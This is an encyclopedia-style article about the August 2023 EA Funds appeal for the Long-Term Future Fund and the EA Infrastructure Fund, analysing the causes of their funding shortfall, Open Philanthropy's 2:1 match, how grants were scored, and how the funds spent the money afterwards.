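# The 2023 post "LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now"

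## The two funds and why their money ran short

*LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (2023) is a fundraising appeal by Caleb Parikh and Linch Zhang of EA Funds, a charitable grantmaker. They posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum on 29 August 2023 and asked the public for about $4.4 million over the next six months. About $2.7 million was for the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made mostly small grants to reduce catastrophic risks, mainly from AI. The other $1.7 million was for the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF), which supported projects that build the effective altruism community. A fund is funding-constrained when it doesn't have enough money to fund every application that meets its own standard.

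Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them are longtermists, who believe the far future matters so much morally that preventing human extinction and comparable catastrophes deserves a high priority. In 2023 the main source of money for longtermist projects was Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker that distributes the fortune of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The two funds were much smaller than Open Philanthropy and depended heavily on it.

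### How EA Funds worked

EA Funds started in 2017 within the Centre for Effective Altruism and split from it in 2020. Besides these two funds, it ran one for animal welfare and one for global health and development. Donors picked a fund and left the choice of projects to its managers. Anyone could apply at any time, for nearly anything within the fund's purpose. Parikh and Zhang counted more than 300 grants of under $300,000 in 2022. As far as they knew, no other funder connected with effective altruism had made as many grants of that size. The grants they describe range from $8,300 for a short Czech introduction to effective altruism to $316,000 for SERI MATS, an eight-week programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. Another paid Daniel Filan $23,544 to make twelve more episodes of a podcast on AI risk. Some of the grants let people test whether they were suited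 to a line of work before they approached larger funders.

Each fund had around five managers at a time, and most had other jobs. Zhang was a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities. Oliver Habryka, another LTFF manager, ran the organisation behind the discussion site LessWrong, and the guest managers included a doctoral student and a magazine editor. EA Funds offered managers $60 an hour, though many worked for free. Parikh was the only full-time employee of EA Funds.

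This reliance on part-timers was deliberate. Grantmakers seldom learn whether a grant worked, especially when it is meant to make a future catastrophe less likely, and Parikh and Zhang argued that people who work on the problems day to day are better judges of proposals. *Closing the LTFF*, the August 2026 announcement of the fund's end, gives the same rationale.

Legally, a gift to either fund was a gift to Effective Ventures, a pair of charities in Britain and the United States that sponsored EA Funds and several other projects. Effective Ventures paid out the grants and handled the legal and technical work. EA Funds' operating costs were about $700,000 a year, most of which went to this work.

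### Spending more than came in

For 2022, Parikh and Zhang put payouts at $12 million for the LTFF and $13 million for the EAIF. The LTFF figure looks too high for a calendar year. The fund's own payout report, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), gives $12.16 million for the sixteen months from January 2022 through April 2023. EA Funds also told a reader in August 2023 that the LTFF had made about $10 million of grants the year before. EA Funds put the LTFF's lifetime total, from 2017 to its closing, at just under $35 million, so those sixteen months account for about a third.

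By any of these figures, the funds' income was lower than their spending. In a footnote to the appeal, Parikh and Zhang put 2022 donations at $7.4 million for the LTFF and $10 million for the EAIF. By their account, Open Philanthropy supplied 40% of the LTFF's funding that year and 84% of the EAIF's, which works out to roughly $3 million and $8.4 million. Bergal and colleagues put the LTFF share at about 45%. So the LTFF had a fairly broad base of donors but was spending faster than they gave, while the EAIF relied on one funder for most of its income.

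By 3 July 2023 the LTFF had $992,870 in reserve, enough for about one more month at the roughly $1 million a month it had been spending that spring. Bergal and colleagues put on hold about the bottom 40% of the grants that had cleared the fund's bar (the minimum average score for approval). This is better evidence of a shortage than anything in the appeal itself, because the managers had already judged these projects worth funding and were holding them back for lack of money.

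### The collapse of FTX

The largest shock to the wider funding landscape was the collapse of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, in November 2022. FTX had launched a philanthropic arm, the FTX Future Fund, that February. By about the middle of the year, the Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including about $20 million for work on AI. Its average grant was far larger than the LTFF's, but the two funds overlapped in smaller grants, since 119 of the 262 were for less than $50,000. Many of these came from "regrantors", more than a hundred people whom the Future Fund had given budgets to spend at their discretion.

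The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022 (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. In their resignation letter, the staff warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had committed to. According to a Reuters report summarised by the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023), some researchers at leading universities never received money they had counted on, and others were trying to return their funding before a court could make them.

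These grantees needed another funder. Open Philanthropy opened a special call for those within its longtermist areas, including people who had received FTX money but wanted to set it aside for the exchange's creditors. It gave individuals among them $753,162 in career-transition support, not counting its grants to organisations. It is unclear how many of the rest turned to the LTFF or the EAIF. Asya Bergal, who chaired the LTFF at the time, said FTX's collapse brought in more applications and made each decision harder, because rejected applicants now had fewer other funders to turn to.

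Bergal and colleagues report that the LTFF received an average of 35 applications a month in the second half of 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 in the first months of 2023. FTX collapsed only seven weeks before the end of 2022, so most of the increase from 35 to 69 must have had other causes. One may be that Bergal, as chair, had replaced three application rounds a year with a form that was always open. The later increase from 69 to 90 fits the FTX explanation better.

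Effective Ventures had received $26.8 million from FTX, according to Protos' *Probe finds Effective Ventures charity acted ‘diligently’ after FTX collapse*, and two of its trustees had roles in FTX's philanthropy. Britain's Charity Commission investigated and found that the trustees had moved quickly to protect the charity's assets. Effective Ventures later settled with the FTX estate and announced in *EV updates* that it would spin off the projects it sponsored. Parikh and Zhang did not give any of this as a reason for the shortage.

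### A higher bar at Open Philanthropy

Within days of FTX's failure, Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist commitments. Holden Karnofsky, then its co-chief executive, said that if FTX's money disappeared, Open Philanthropy would have many more projects to choose between and would have to turn down a larger share. He added that its own capital had shrunk over the year as the stock market fell, particularly Meta shares, and that the longtermist community and Open Philanthropy's spending on it were both growing.

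The pause lasted about a month and a half. To set a new bar, staff ranked nearly all the longtermist grants of the previous 18 months, and some that FTX's funders had made, and sorted them into tiers. They then asked how much they could spend each year if the available capital had to last 20 to 50 years. In January 2023 Open Philanthropy announced that grants in the top four tiers, about 40% of its own past longtermist grantmaking by value, would still qualify outright. A fifth tier, which brought the total to about 70%, would qualify under certain conditions, for example if the grant took little time to investigate. Karnofsky's single best estimate was that 55% of the past money would have met the new bar.

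This change raised the standard for grants but didn't cut the budget. Karnofsky expected total longtermist spending to stay flat or go up, because so many good projects had lost their other backers. An applicant just below the new standard would still have been turned down, and a fund with an open application form was an obvious place to try next. Nobody published a count of the people who did this, so this part of the explanation is plausible but undocumented.

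### Why ordinary donors gave less

Public donations fell as well. In an organisational update of 2 August 2023, EA Funds wrote that these donations had been declining for a year and projected about $120,000 a month for the LTFF and $67,000 for the EAIF if nothing changed. The 2022 totals without Open Philanthropy's share were about $370,000 a month for the LTFF and $130,000 for the EAIF, so the projections imply falls of about two-thirds and half. The real fall in regular giving was probably smaller, because the 2022 figures include the December giving season and perhaps a few large one-off gifts.

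Parikh and Zhang said they were guessing at the reasons for the drop. They thought much of it was "likely" due to FTX, partly because other longtermist organisations now had budget shortfalls and were competing for the same donors. They guessed that weak technology shares and cryptocurrency prices explained some of the rest. That guess is reasonable, because many donors in this community work in technology or hold crypto, but Parikh and Zhang offered no survey of lapsed donors to support it. There is better evidence for the markets' effect on Open Philanthropy, because Karnofsky described it from the inside.

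EA Funds had also neglected its donors. Parikh admitted in the August update that he had spent relatively little time on them, preferring to attract good applications and improve the grantmaking. In reply to a reader, EA Funds estimated that it spent about a hundred times as long evaluating and ranking grants as raising money. This mattered less when a single large funder covered much of the budget.

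### The separation from Open Philanthropy

The August update announced that Open Philanthropy would stop making fixed grants to the two funds and would instead match public donations for six months, adding $2 for each $1 up to a limit. Open Philanthropy had provided five-sixths of the EAIF's income, and that money now depended on how much other people gave. The update also announced that Max Daniel was stepping down as chair of the EAIF that day and that Bergal planned to step down as chair of the LTFF by October.

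Both chairs also worked for Open Philanthropy. Bergal had taken a job there in April 2021, two months after becoming chair, and Daniel in November 2022. Their supervisor at Open Philanthropy, Claire Zabel, sat on the British board of Effective Ventures and met Parikh regularly to advise him on running EA Funds. Open Philanthropy also paid EA Funds' entire operating budget. An applicant whom Open Philanthropy had turned down, or who wanted to criticise it in public, could fairly wonder how independent the two funds were from it.

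Open Philanthropy staff proposed the separation to Parikh early in 2023. Parikh wrote that since the end of the Future Fund, both sides had become more interested in having a visibly independent grantmaker. Small projects would then rely less on one funder, and people might feel freer to disagree with Open Philanthropy. He also favoured separating because several fund managers had told him they should give Open Philanthropy's views more weight in their decisions than either he or the Open Philanthropy employee who evaluated EA Funds thought necessary. Independence would also let EA Funds try things that Open Philanthropy considered less promising, and each organisation's mistakes would reflect less directly on the other. Parikh and Zhang also argued to donors that, under fixed grants, an extra dollar from the public could lead Open Philanthropy to give a dollar less, so that the donor in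 effect paid for whatever Open Philanthropy funded next.

Zabel, writing for Open Philanthropy in the same update, was less enthusiastic. She wanted the match to amplify the judgement of outside donors who had evaluated the funds and found them worth supporting, and she warned readers not to take it as a strong endorsement. Open Philanthropy had often liked the projects the funds found, and supporting other grantmakers helped guard against its own blind spots. But it also wanted to spend its money on what it thought best, and the matching money would otherwise have gone to other longtermist grants.

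Parikh listed substantial funding gaps and the rejection of promising applications among the expected drawbacks of the change. Four weeks later, the appeal described the shortage as "unexpectedly large". Its size may well have been a surprise, but a good part of the shortage followed from a decision that EA Funds had agreed to and thought worth the drawbacks.

### A part-time staff under a growing load

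Besides being short of money, the LTFF had a structure that Bergal thought unsuited to its growing number of applications. In 2020 it received 211 applications and funded 34. Between March 2022 and March 2023 it received 878 and funded 263, but its managers still worked on it for between three and ten hours a week. Managers with demanding jobs elsewhere could not promise regular hours, and the chair had no real authority to hold them to deadlines. Accepting applications year-round added to the problem, because managers now had to track many separate deadlines instead of setting aside a few busy weeks per round. Managers also left often, and each new one needed more of Bergal's time, so she became a bottleneck.

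The median wait for a decision was 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023, but some applicants waited far longer, and Bergal put the mean across all applications at 54 days. She accepted a good share of the blame for the delays. In a comment on the August update, one applicant wrote that their experience with EA Funds was a significant part of their decision to close AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people enter the field.

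Bergal suggested hiring more managers or a full-time chair. Recruitment had always been hard, especially for technical AI safety, where the people best able to judge a proposal usually preferred to do research. Bergal partly agreed with them, and admitted that this had made her a poor recruiter. A former LTFF manager argued that the fund looked for staff in too narrow a circle, and that people with more time and less expertise could do the job well if they had proper support. This manager had left after FTX's collapse and chose not to come back, partly because they were uneasy about how much money moved within existing social circles with little supervision.

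The shortages of money and staff made each other worse. In replies to comments on the appeal, Zhang described a chicken-and-egg problem in which the LTFF needed good applications, good grantmakers and money all at once. A strong candidate for chair would want some assurance that the fund would have enough to give away, and good applicants would eventually stop applying to a fund that might not be able to pay. Zhang wrote that if $100,000 a month turned out to be the new normal, the LTFF would have to think seriously about scaling down or closing.

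## How the shortfall was calculated and what the appeal raised

Parikh and Zhang wanted the LTFF to spend $1 million a month, ten times the $100,000 a month that worried Zhang, and the EAIF to spend $800,000 a month. They calculated each fund's need by multiplying its monthly target by six and adding $200,000 for operating costs, which gave $6.2 million for the LTFF and $5.0 million for the EAIF.

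The public did not have to supply all of this, because Open Philanthropy's 2:1 match would add up to $3.5 million per fund. If the public gave *D* million dollars, a fund would receive

*D* + min(2*D*, 3.5) million dollars.

The match runs out when *D* reaches 1.75, at which point the fund has $5.25 million. The EAIF needed slightly less than that, $5.0 million, so the match would cover two-thirds and donors had to give the remaining third, about $1.7 million. The LTFF needed more than $5.25 million, so it would use all of Open Philanthropy's $3.5 million, and donors had to give the remaining $2.7 million.

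| Six months, in millions | LTFF | EAIF |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | $6.0 | $4.8 |
| Operating costs | $0.2 | $0.2 |
| Total need | $6.2 | $5.0 |
| Open Philanthropy's match | $3.5 | $3.3 |
| Public donations needed | $2.7 | $1.7 |
| Public donations expected anyway | $0.7 | $0.4 |
| Extra donations sought | $2.0 | $1.3 |

Parikh estimated the donations "expected anyway" by extending past trends. The headline request of $4.4 million included $1.1 million that he thought would arrive without an appeal.

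Four weeks earlier, on 2 August, EA Funds had estimated that the LTFF needed $1.27 million in extra donations. It had assumed that Open Philanthropy's match would triple every donation, overlooking the $3.5 million cap on the match. With the $720,000 EA Funds expected anyway, public donations would have come to about $2 million, which would have required a match of nearly $4 million. With the cap, the LTFF would have needed about $1.8 million extra. This correction explains most of the increase to $2.0 million, and the new charge for operating costs explains nearly all the rest.

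The cap also made the LTFF's request very sensitive to its target. If Parikh and Zhang had aimed for $800,000 a month instead of $1 million, the LTFF would have needed about $1.7 million from the public instead of $2.7 million.

### How firm the targets were

The LTFF's target of $1 million a month had a reasonable basis. After FTX collapsed, Bergal estimated where the fund's bar should be, based on funding gaps and available money across longtermist work. The target was the amount the LTFF could spend at that bar, and the fund spent about that much per month that spring.

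Over the longer period of sixteen months to April 2023, Bergal and colleagues recommended $13.0 million of grants, a lower rate of about $810,000 a month. They calculated that the new bar would have ruled out 28% of the grants the LTFF made earlier in 2022, so the $1 million a month probably depended on the larger number of applications in 2023. They hoped to raise at least $10 million for the coming year, about $830,000 a month. Habryka, another LTFF manager, said in the appeal that he was unsure how valuable funding beyond about $2 million would be.

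The EAIF's target was a much rougher estimate. Parikh and Zhang took the fund's past spending and kept the part they believed would clear Open Philanthropy's bar for community-building projects. They said they had only brief input from Open Philanthropy and had not checked whether it agreed. The EAIF recommended $11.3 million of grants in 2022, or about $940,000 a month, so a target of $800,000 a month implies that about 85% of that money would have qualified. Karnofsky's estimate for Open Philanthropy's own longtermist grants was 55%. The two sets of grants differed, but it would be surprising if the EAIF's had done so much better.

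Some weeks after the appeal, EA Funds published a payout report for the EAIF that casts more doubt on the target. *June 2023* (Barnes and Zhang, 2023) shows that the fund recommended only $2.08 million of grants between January and early June 2023, or about $400,000 a month, which is half the target. Applicants also asked for less, requesting $17.1 million in those five months compared with $77.8 million in all of 2022. The fund had received 280 applications by early June, a pace of about 650 a year, while the appeal put the figure at about 1,000 a year for each fund. Some of the low spending may reflect the shortage, since managers already expected to be short of money when they assessed at least one of the larger grants. Still, donors reading the appeal in August could not have known that the EAIF was asking for money to double its spending.

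### What the match was worth to a donor

Open Philanthropy made the match conditional on the funds operating broadly as before. It also excluded donors who gave the two funds more than $5 million a year or the wider field more than $20 million. Zabel explained that matching such donors could make the funds more dependent on the field's existing large donors.

With the match, a $1 donation put $3 into the LTFF. But Open Philanthropy would probably have spent its $2 on other longtermist grants, so the match helped only if the LTFF would use that money better. Suppose a dollar that Open Philanthropy spends elsewhere is worth a fraction *v* of a dollar at the LTFF. The donation then adds 3 and takes away 2*v*, so its value, measured in unmatched LTFF dollars, is

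3 − 2*v* = 1 + 2(1 − *v*).

In a comment, Zhang calculated that a matched dollar is worth 1.2 unmatched dollars if *v* is 0.9, and 2.8 if *v* is 0.1. The match adds nothing for a donor who thinks both uses of the money are equally good (*v* = 1). For a donor who prefers Open Philanthropy's other grants, *v* is above 1 and a matched dollar is worth less than an unmatched one.

Zhang doubted that donors should rely on this calculation alone. Two donors might each think their own money does ten times as much good as the other's. If they know each other well and cooperate on other things, they should probably look for an arrangement that suits them both rather than just try to capture each other's money.

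The formula also assumes that the donation causes Open Philanthropy to pay out money it would otherwise have kept for other grants. If other people's donations would have used up the $3.5 million anyway, an extra dollar adds only $1 to the fund. Donors to the LTFF used up its match more than a month before the deadline, so in hindsight an extra dollar to the LTFF was worth roughly a dollar, whatever the donor thought of Open Philanthropy, unless it encouraged other people to give. The EAIF's match never filled, so each matched dollar brought in two more.

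Michael St Jules, a reader, asked what Open Philanthropy would otherwise do with the matching money. Parikh replied that he didn't have a great sense of this, but thought Open Philanthropy's past grants and its offer of a match were some evidence that it considered the alternatives worse. Zhang answered that the important question was how much worse they were. Parikh's evidence is weak, given Zabel's warning that the match was not a strong endorsement. If Open Philanthropy had thought the LTFF was clearly better than its other options, it could have kept giving to it directly, although it also wanted the funds to find other supporters.

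St Jules suggested a less flattering interpretation, that the match might be an exit grant. Open Philanthropy had earlier spun off its criminal justice reform work with one last large grant, after deciding that the work no longer met its bar. It had recently raised its longtermist bar, and he thought it plausible that EA Funds now fell below it. Even if EA Funds still met the bar, Open Philanthropy might prefer to choose the grants itself, and it would have slightly more staff time to do so with Bergal and Daniel leaving the funds.

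The size of the match doesn't show whether Open Philanthropy's support would continue. The $3.5 million for the LTFF over six months was more than Open Philanthropy had given it in all of 2022, but it could also have been a generous final payment. Open Philanthropy said it might match donations again later, plausibly at a lower rate, but made no promises.

### What came in

Zhang posted the first results on 13 September. Counting money in the bank and extremely credible promises, the LTFF had raised about $1.1 million and the EAIF about $500,000, or about $3.3 million and $1.5 million with the match. Zhang wrote that neither fund was still "very funding constrained" for the next six months, though both could make good use of more. Over that period, the money would let the LTFF spend about $550,000 a month and the EAIF about $250,000, or 55% and 31% of their targets. Zhang expected further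 donations, but if a fund with about a third of its target is no longer very short of money, the target was closer to an ideal budget than to the minimum the fund needed.

By 21 December, the public had donated the $1.75 million needed to fill the LTFF's match. It is hard to know how much of this the appeal added. On 1 September, Zhang had guessed that an ordinary end-of-year campaign would raise $1 million to $2 million, which Parikh's forecast of $0.7 million seems to have left out. Zhang also thought that the appeal had led some regular donors to give earlier than usual. So the appeal brought money forward when the LTFF had little left, but many donors might have given by December anyway.

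Giving to the EAIF was much slower. Zhang (2023) wrote in *What do Marginal Grants at EAIF Look Like?* that the fund had only about $1.5 million committed or in reserve on 12 October. By 21 December it had used $1.3 million of its match, and Zhang suggested that donors who rated the two funds about equally should now choose the EAIF. Parikh and Zhang reported in an update to *EA Infrastructure Fund's Plan to Focus on Principles-First EA* (2023) that it had used about $1.5 million of the match by 2 January. Ten days later, Barnes, Zhang and Parikh (2024) wrote in *EA Infrastructure Fund Ask Us Anything (January 2024)* that about $2 million was still available and that donors were unlikely to use it up without readers' help.

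The EAIF's next payout report, *March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024), gives the near-final result. Individuals had donated about $1.2 million since the end of August. Open Philanthropy had matched about $1 million of that, which brought the EAIF about $2 million of the $3.5 million in matching funds on offer. In total, the EAIF received about $3.2 million, roughly two-thirds of the $5.0 million it had sought.

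In December 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to EA Funds totaling $5,026,513. That is close to the $4.8 million in matching money the two funds had earned by 21 December, but the grants also covered operating costs, and Open Philanthropy gave no breakdown. The last fixed support before the match was $3.37 million for grants and operations in May 2023, according to *Effective Altruism Funds* (2023), a notice from the foundation Good Ventures.

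### What the LTFF went on to spend

According to *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024), the LTFF recommended $6.29 million of grants over those eleven months, or about $570,000 a month. The total was slightly more than the appeal had budgeted for six months. Excluding May 2023, when the LTFF was probably still spending around $1 million, the average was nearer $530,000 a month, very close to what Zhang had said the September money would allow.

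The LTFF saved money mainly by rejecting more applications. It approved 19.3% of applications in this period, compared with 37.4% in the previous one, and the number of grants paid fell from about 20 a month to 13. The average grant paid hardly changed, going from about $37,000 to $38,000.

Zhang and colleagues say that the LTFF raised its funding bar several times as it ran short of cash, and that the bar peaked around September 2023. After donations came in, they lowered it to about its early-2023 level. This supports the claim that the LTFF was funding-constrained in August, but it cannot confirm the target of $1 million a month, because the fund never had enough money to try it. Other things had changed too. The LTFF handled about 75 applications a month, compared with 90 received in early 2023, and Parikh was interim chair while also running EA Funds. A lower acceptance rate could partly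 reflect weaker applications, and the published figures don't separate this from the effect of the higher bar.

### The EAIF's unspent money

The EAIF's spending is harder to reconcile with the appeal. In the nine and a half months to March 2024, it recommended about $1.7 million in grants, or about $180,000 a month, which was less than a quarter of the target. Zhang and colleagues reported reserves of $2.3 million at the end of the period, enough for more than a year at that rate.

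Grantmaking also slowed after the appeal brought in money. The awards on Zhang's list add up to about $630,000 from mid-June to the end of August, $440,000 from September to December and $150,000 from January to March. The list leaves out some approved grants that EA Funds had not yet paid. Adding the largest one the report describes, $168,000 for a Rethink Priorities model that compares the cost-effectiveness of different causes, would not reverse the decline.

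In January, while the EAIF was building up this reserve, Barnes and colleagues told donors that many great projects were going unfunded or underfunded. Parikh said that over the previous three months the fund had moved towards projects its managers felt more confident about, mostly because of its funding constraints. Both statements could be sincere, since the match was about to end, the managers could not count on much income afterwards, and a cautious manager would keep some money back. But by spring at the latest, lack of cash can't have been the main limit on the EAIF's spending.

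The EAIF's managers also narrowed its purpose. In late 2023, Parikh and Zhang proposed concentrating on research that compares causes and on building a community around the general principles of effective altruism. Groups devoted to AI safety or animal welfare, and organisations raising money for global health charities, would have to seek funding elsewhere. Applications fell too. The fund had received more than 50 a month in early 2023, but it decided on 266 in nine and a half months, or 28 a month. Some people may have stayed away because they had read that the EAIF had no money, so the low spending doesn't prove that there were too few good projects in August 2023. It does suggest that, without more staff and applications, the EAIF would have struggled to spend $800,000 a month even if donors had given everything it asked for.

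In November 2024, EAIF manager Harri Besceli wrote in *EAIF isn't currently funding constrained* that the fund had $3.3 million available and had made $1.1 million of grants so far that year. He said more donations would not change its immediate decisions. The fund's bar for grants was higher than in previous years, and he was quite uncertain about where to set it.

A reader thought it odd that the EAIF had money to spare while projects such as EA Poland were short of it. Besceli answered that the fund often turned down projects he thought did some good, because the money could do more in other fields, such as animal welfare. A fund that applies this standard can have plenty of money while the projects it was set up to support are short of it. The managers raised the standard between the 2023 and 2024 statements, so the two don't directly contradict each other.

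Besceli reversed the announcement on 5 May 2025 in a note saying that the EAIF was now more funding-constrained. He also wrote that some readers had misunderstood him to mean that the effective altruism community didn't need much more infrastructure. Whether the fund was constrained depended mainly on its reserves and the applications it happened to receive, and both had changed by then. Open Philanthropy had withdrawn from some areas, and established organisations were asking the EAIF for larger sums, including one that received $393,510. The managers had also begun to seek out applicants and found that less than a week's work brought in strong ones.

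In *Marginal Funding at EAIF*, Besceli (2025) expected grants for 2025 to reach $2.8 million, twice the 2024 total, and asked for $1.9 million to continue at that level in 2026. The $2.8 million for the full year was still well below the $4.8 million that Parikh and Zhang had planned to grant in six months.

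## What extra donations would buy, and whether to give at once

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) approved its highest-rated applications first and went further down the list as money came in, so what a donation paid for depended on how much other people had already given. A marginal grant is one the fund would make only if it received additional money. In August 2023, Zhang and Parikh described such grants in the fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, a companion to the appeal. They warned that donors sometimes wrongly assume their money supports a charity's average work, or even its best.

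### How an application got its score

For each application, one manager acted as principal investigator, weighed the likely benefits and drawbacks against the cost, and gave a score from −5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores. The fund approved the grant if the average score was above a threshold. This threshold was 2.0 until November 2022, 2.5 from then until July 2023, and 2.9 by August, when money was short.

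In principle, a score of zero meant that the grant would be no better than burning the money, and a negative score meant that the project would do harm. In practice, managers mainly tried to judge whether an application would clear the threshold, and they scored less carefully when the answer was obvious.

In a public question session that September, Zhang said two or three people typically rated each application. Daniel Eth, a guest manager, added that large or borderline grants tended to get more raters. But Habryka said that at that time one manager evaluated the vast majority of grants, and the chair then checked the result. If Habryka was right, many of the averages were close to one person's opinion.

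The acceptance rate roughly halved as the threshold rose, and the higher threshold is a likelier reason than weaker applications. The share of applications that managers rejected at first sight fell from about 25%, by the figures of Bergal and colleagues, to 19%, by those of Zhang and colleagues. If applications had become much weaker, that share would probably have risen, unless managers had changed what they rejected at first sight.

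### Five funding levels

To show donors what their money might buy, Parikh ranked all the applications from the previous six months by average score. He then added up their costs from the top down to find the total cost of funding everything above any given threshold. He divided the list into five groups by the budget needed to reach them, and he and Zhang picked applications at random from each group. Zhang altered and blended these into fictional examples to keep the applicants anonymous.

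| Six-month budget | Threshold | Examples of grants added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Above 2.9 | $55,000 for a theoretical computer scientist to spend a year looking for new ways that advanced AI models fail; $4,000 for an expert to work with a biosecurity team for three weeks |
| $1 million | Above 2.9 | $120,000 for a machine-learning researcher to spend a year on a new way of interpreting AI models; $7,500 to help a physics doctoral student move into AI safety |
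| $5 million | 2.5 | $75,000 for a recent master's graduate to work with a senior researcher on safety tests; $15,000 to translate a series of blog posts into Spanish |
| $7.5 million | 2.0 | $85,000 for a computer scientist whose earlier grant had produced no substantial results |
| $10 million | Below 2.0 | $2,000 for a student to present a paper that the managers did not consider especially important |

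Each level includes everything above it. The $100,000 level was hypothetical, since many managers would probably have quit if the fund had so little to give. The $1 million level roughly matched the fund's reserves and firm promises, and the $5 million level was about what it hoped to spend. The threshold of 2.9 fell between these two, so a new donation in August would have paid for projects in the upper part of the $5 million group. By 13 September, Zhang estimated that the fund could pay for everything at the $1 million level and about half of what the $5 million level added.

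Zhang also described a typical borderline applicant as a student in the last years of a degree at a leading university, or a recent graduate, who wants a stipend for independent research. The applicant shows some interest in the field and above-average ability, and may have a well-known mentor who likes the project, but the fund's managers aren't excited by it. Zhang thought the median application of this kind would have passed a threshold of 2.0 but fallen a little short of 2.5.

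The ranking had several weaknesses, most of which Zhang and Parikh acknowledged. Scores were imprecise away from the threshold, so the order of applications within the top two groups is probably the least reliable part of the list. The short descriptions also leave out most of what the managers knew about the applicants, which strongly influenced their decisions. A reader pointed out that each application had the same chance of selection, whatever its size. The fund's grants mostly ranged from $2,000 to $169,000, and with so few examples, small grants could easily give a misleading picture of where most of the money went.

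In November 2023 Parikh published a narrower list of ten fictionalised applications, based on the best ones the fund had recently turned down for lack of money. The requests ranged from $7,000 to $130,000. One was $25,000 for a former academic to study how Australia could survive a nuclear war in the northern hemisphere, and another was $10,000 to help a British think-tank fellow get the green card needed for most US national security jobs. When asked why the list did not include grants just above the bar, the fund replied that they looked much the same as the ones listed. So the first few rejected projects were probably not much worse than the last few accepted ones, which is what a donor would hope to find in a fund short of money.

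The Long-Term Future Fund published another nine borderline cases in November 2024, ranging from $6,000 for a part-time project to replace pieces of a neural network with readable programs to $175,000 for three years of doctoral work on predicting how AI systems behave. The fund did not specify in the post which it had accepted, and a reader complained that this made the bar hard to see. Most of these applicants had published research, which suggests a strong group, but the fund fictionalised the cases and wrote them up for donors, so they can't establish that applicants had improved.

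### What the managers said

Three of the fund's managers gave donors their own opinions in the appeal or the question session. Habryka thought the next $1.3 million, or about $430,000 before the match, would pay for some of the best grants available in Habryka's time as a grantmaker. Many of the applications came from people who had just finished the SERI MATS programme and wanted to continue their projects from it. Habryka considered these applications better than usual and urgent, presumably because the applicants would have to find other work if they weren't funded.

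Habryka's recommendation is fairly strong testimony because it came from someone who had "a bunch of reservations" about the LTFF, was unsure about its future, and had avoided raising money for it in public. But Habryka was unsure about the value of donations beyond about $2 million, and later explained that the fund had too few staff to use a much larger sum well.

Lawrence Chan, a guest manager who had recently joined to evaluate technical AI safety projects, wanted to fund a third to a half of a batch he had read. He thought the LTFF could use another $2 million to $3 million. His estimate came from one batch, but his standard was not unusually generous. Bergal and colleagues report that the fund accepted half of its applications in the sixteen months to April 2023, excluding those rejected at first sight.

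A reader asked in the question session why Open Philanthropy wasn't funding these projects if they were so good. Bergal, who worked there while chairing the LTFF, answered that only about 10% of the LTFF's higher-rated applicants also applied to Open Philanthropy. The grants Habryka had in mind were probably in AI safety research, for which Open Philanthropy had no open application form and very few staff. She thought it might still fund some of the MATS participants. Bergal had not looked closely at the fund's current top applications and neither endorsed nor disputed Habryka's opinion of them. Her answer makes it less likely that Open Philanthropy had already considered and rejected most of these projects, but some might have found money without the LTFF.

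### Now or in three months

Habryka advised undecided donors to give at once rather than in December, because larger funders would probably have stepped in by then. Aaron Bergman, a reader, asked how much the timing mattered. Parikh guessed that $100 now was as useful to the funds as $140 in three months, or about $350 in six months, after the match had ended. He called these figures mostly a gut impression.

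Most of the six-month figure comes from losing the match. With the match, $100 given in August put $300 into the fund. A donation of $350 after the match would put in $350. Measured in money the fund received, Parikh was valuing early dollars only about 17% more highly:

350 / 300 ≈ 1.17.

The match does not explain the three-month figure, because it would still be open in late November and would triple both the early $100 and the later $140. Early dollars had to be worth 40% more for some other reason. Parikh said that the funds had unusually good applications and unusually little money, and that he expected more donations later in the year. The premium for speed was larger over three months than over six, which is a little odd. Perhaps he expected December giving to leave the funds temporarily well supplied, or perhaps his two guesses are inconsistent.

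Jeff Kaufman, another reader, pointed out that Parikh had said "useful to us", while donors generally care about what is useful to the world. Parikh did mean useful to the two funds. Any matching money the funds missed would probably still go to other longtermist grants.

The LTFF's own policy made the timing of donations more important. The fund spread donations over a few months but generally did not save them from one year to the next. It raised its bar for grants when money was short and lowered it when money was plentiful, so a dollar could do much more good in a lean month. Zhang and Parikh said the fund had this policy because its managers were not experts on when longtermists should spend their money, it could not invest idle cash as well as its donors could, and donors had complained in the past about slow payouts.

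Tyler Maule, a donor, doubted that the difference could be as large as Parikh thought. A 40% premium over three months equals an interest rate of 160% a year, or about 280% with compounding. Maule argued that someone would surely take advantage of this, for example by taking out a loan or making a regular donation early. Eth replied that the first step was to tell donors about the shortage, which the appeal was doing.

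Maule also suggested that the fund borrow $300,000 against the $3 million to $6 million it might receive by the end of the year. Maule offered what was in effect a loan, an immediate donation to the LTFF if EA Funds paid 120% of the sum to its Animal Welfare Fund in December. Zhang welcomed the offer but wanted to see first whether the appeal worked. Zhang reasoned that if donors ignored an urgent public request, the forecast for December was probably too high, and borrowing against it would be risky. Large donors who could only give later could still make a firm promise, which the fund might be able to borrow against.

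Maule also proposed paying stipends in instalments. After a quick look at the example grants, Maule thought that many were salaries or stipends for six to twelve months, and that the fund could pay half now and the rest when more money arrived. Only six of the 20 examples fit that description, though they include the two largest. One manager replied that even a twelve-month grant is a precarious way to live. With only three months of secure income, the manager argued, many researchers would spend much of their time looking for jobs, some would leave for universities or companies, and project leaders would struggle to hire anyone. Maule accepted that paying in full was better for each person but would still rather pay 14 researchers in instalments than 10 in full up front.

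That is a good argument if the 40% premium is real, but Zhang was unsure about Parikh's figures and did not defend the number. Zhang said the practical choice was between $100,000 the fund knew about and $140,000 a donor was privately thinking of giving later. The fund could not plan with the second sum. This is a sensible reason to give early, or to announce a gift early, but a weaker claim than Parikh's.

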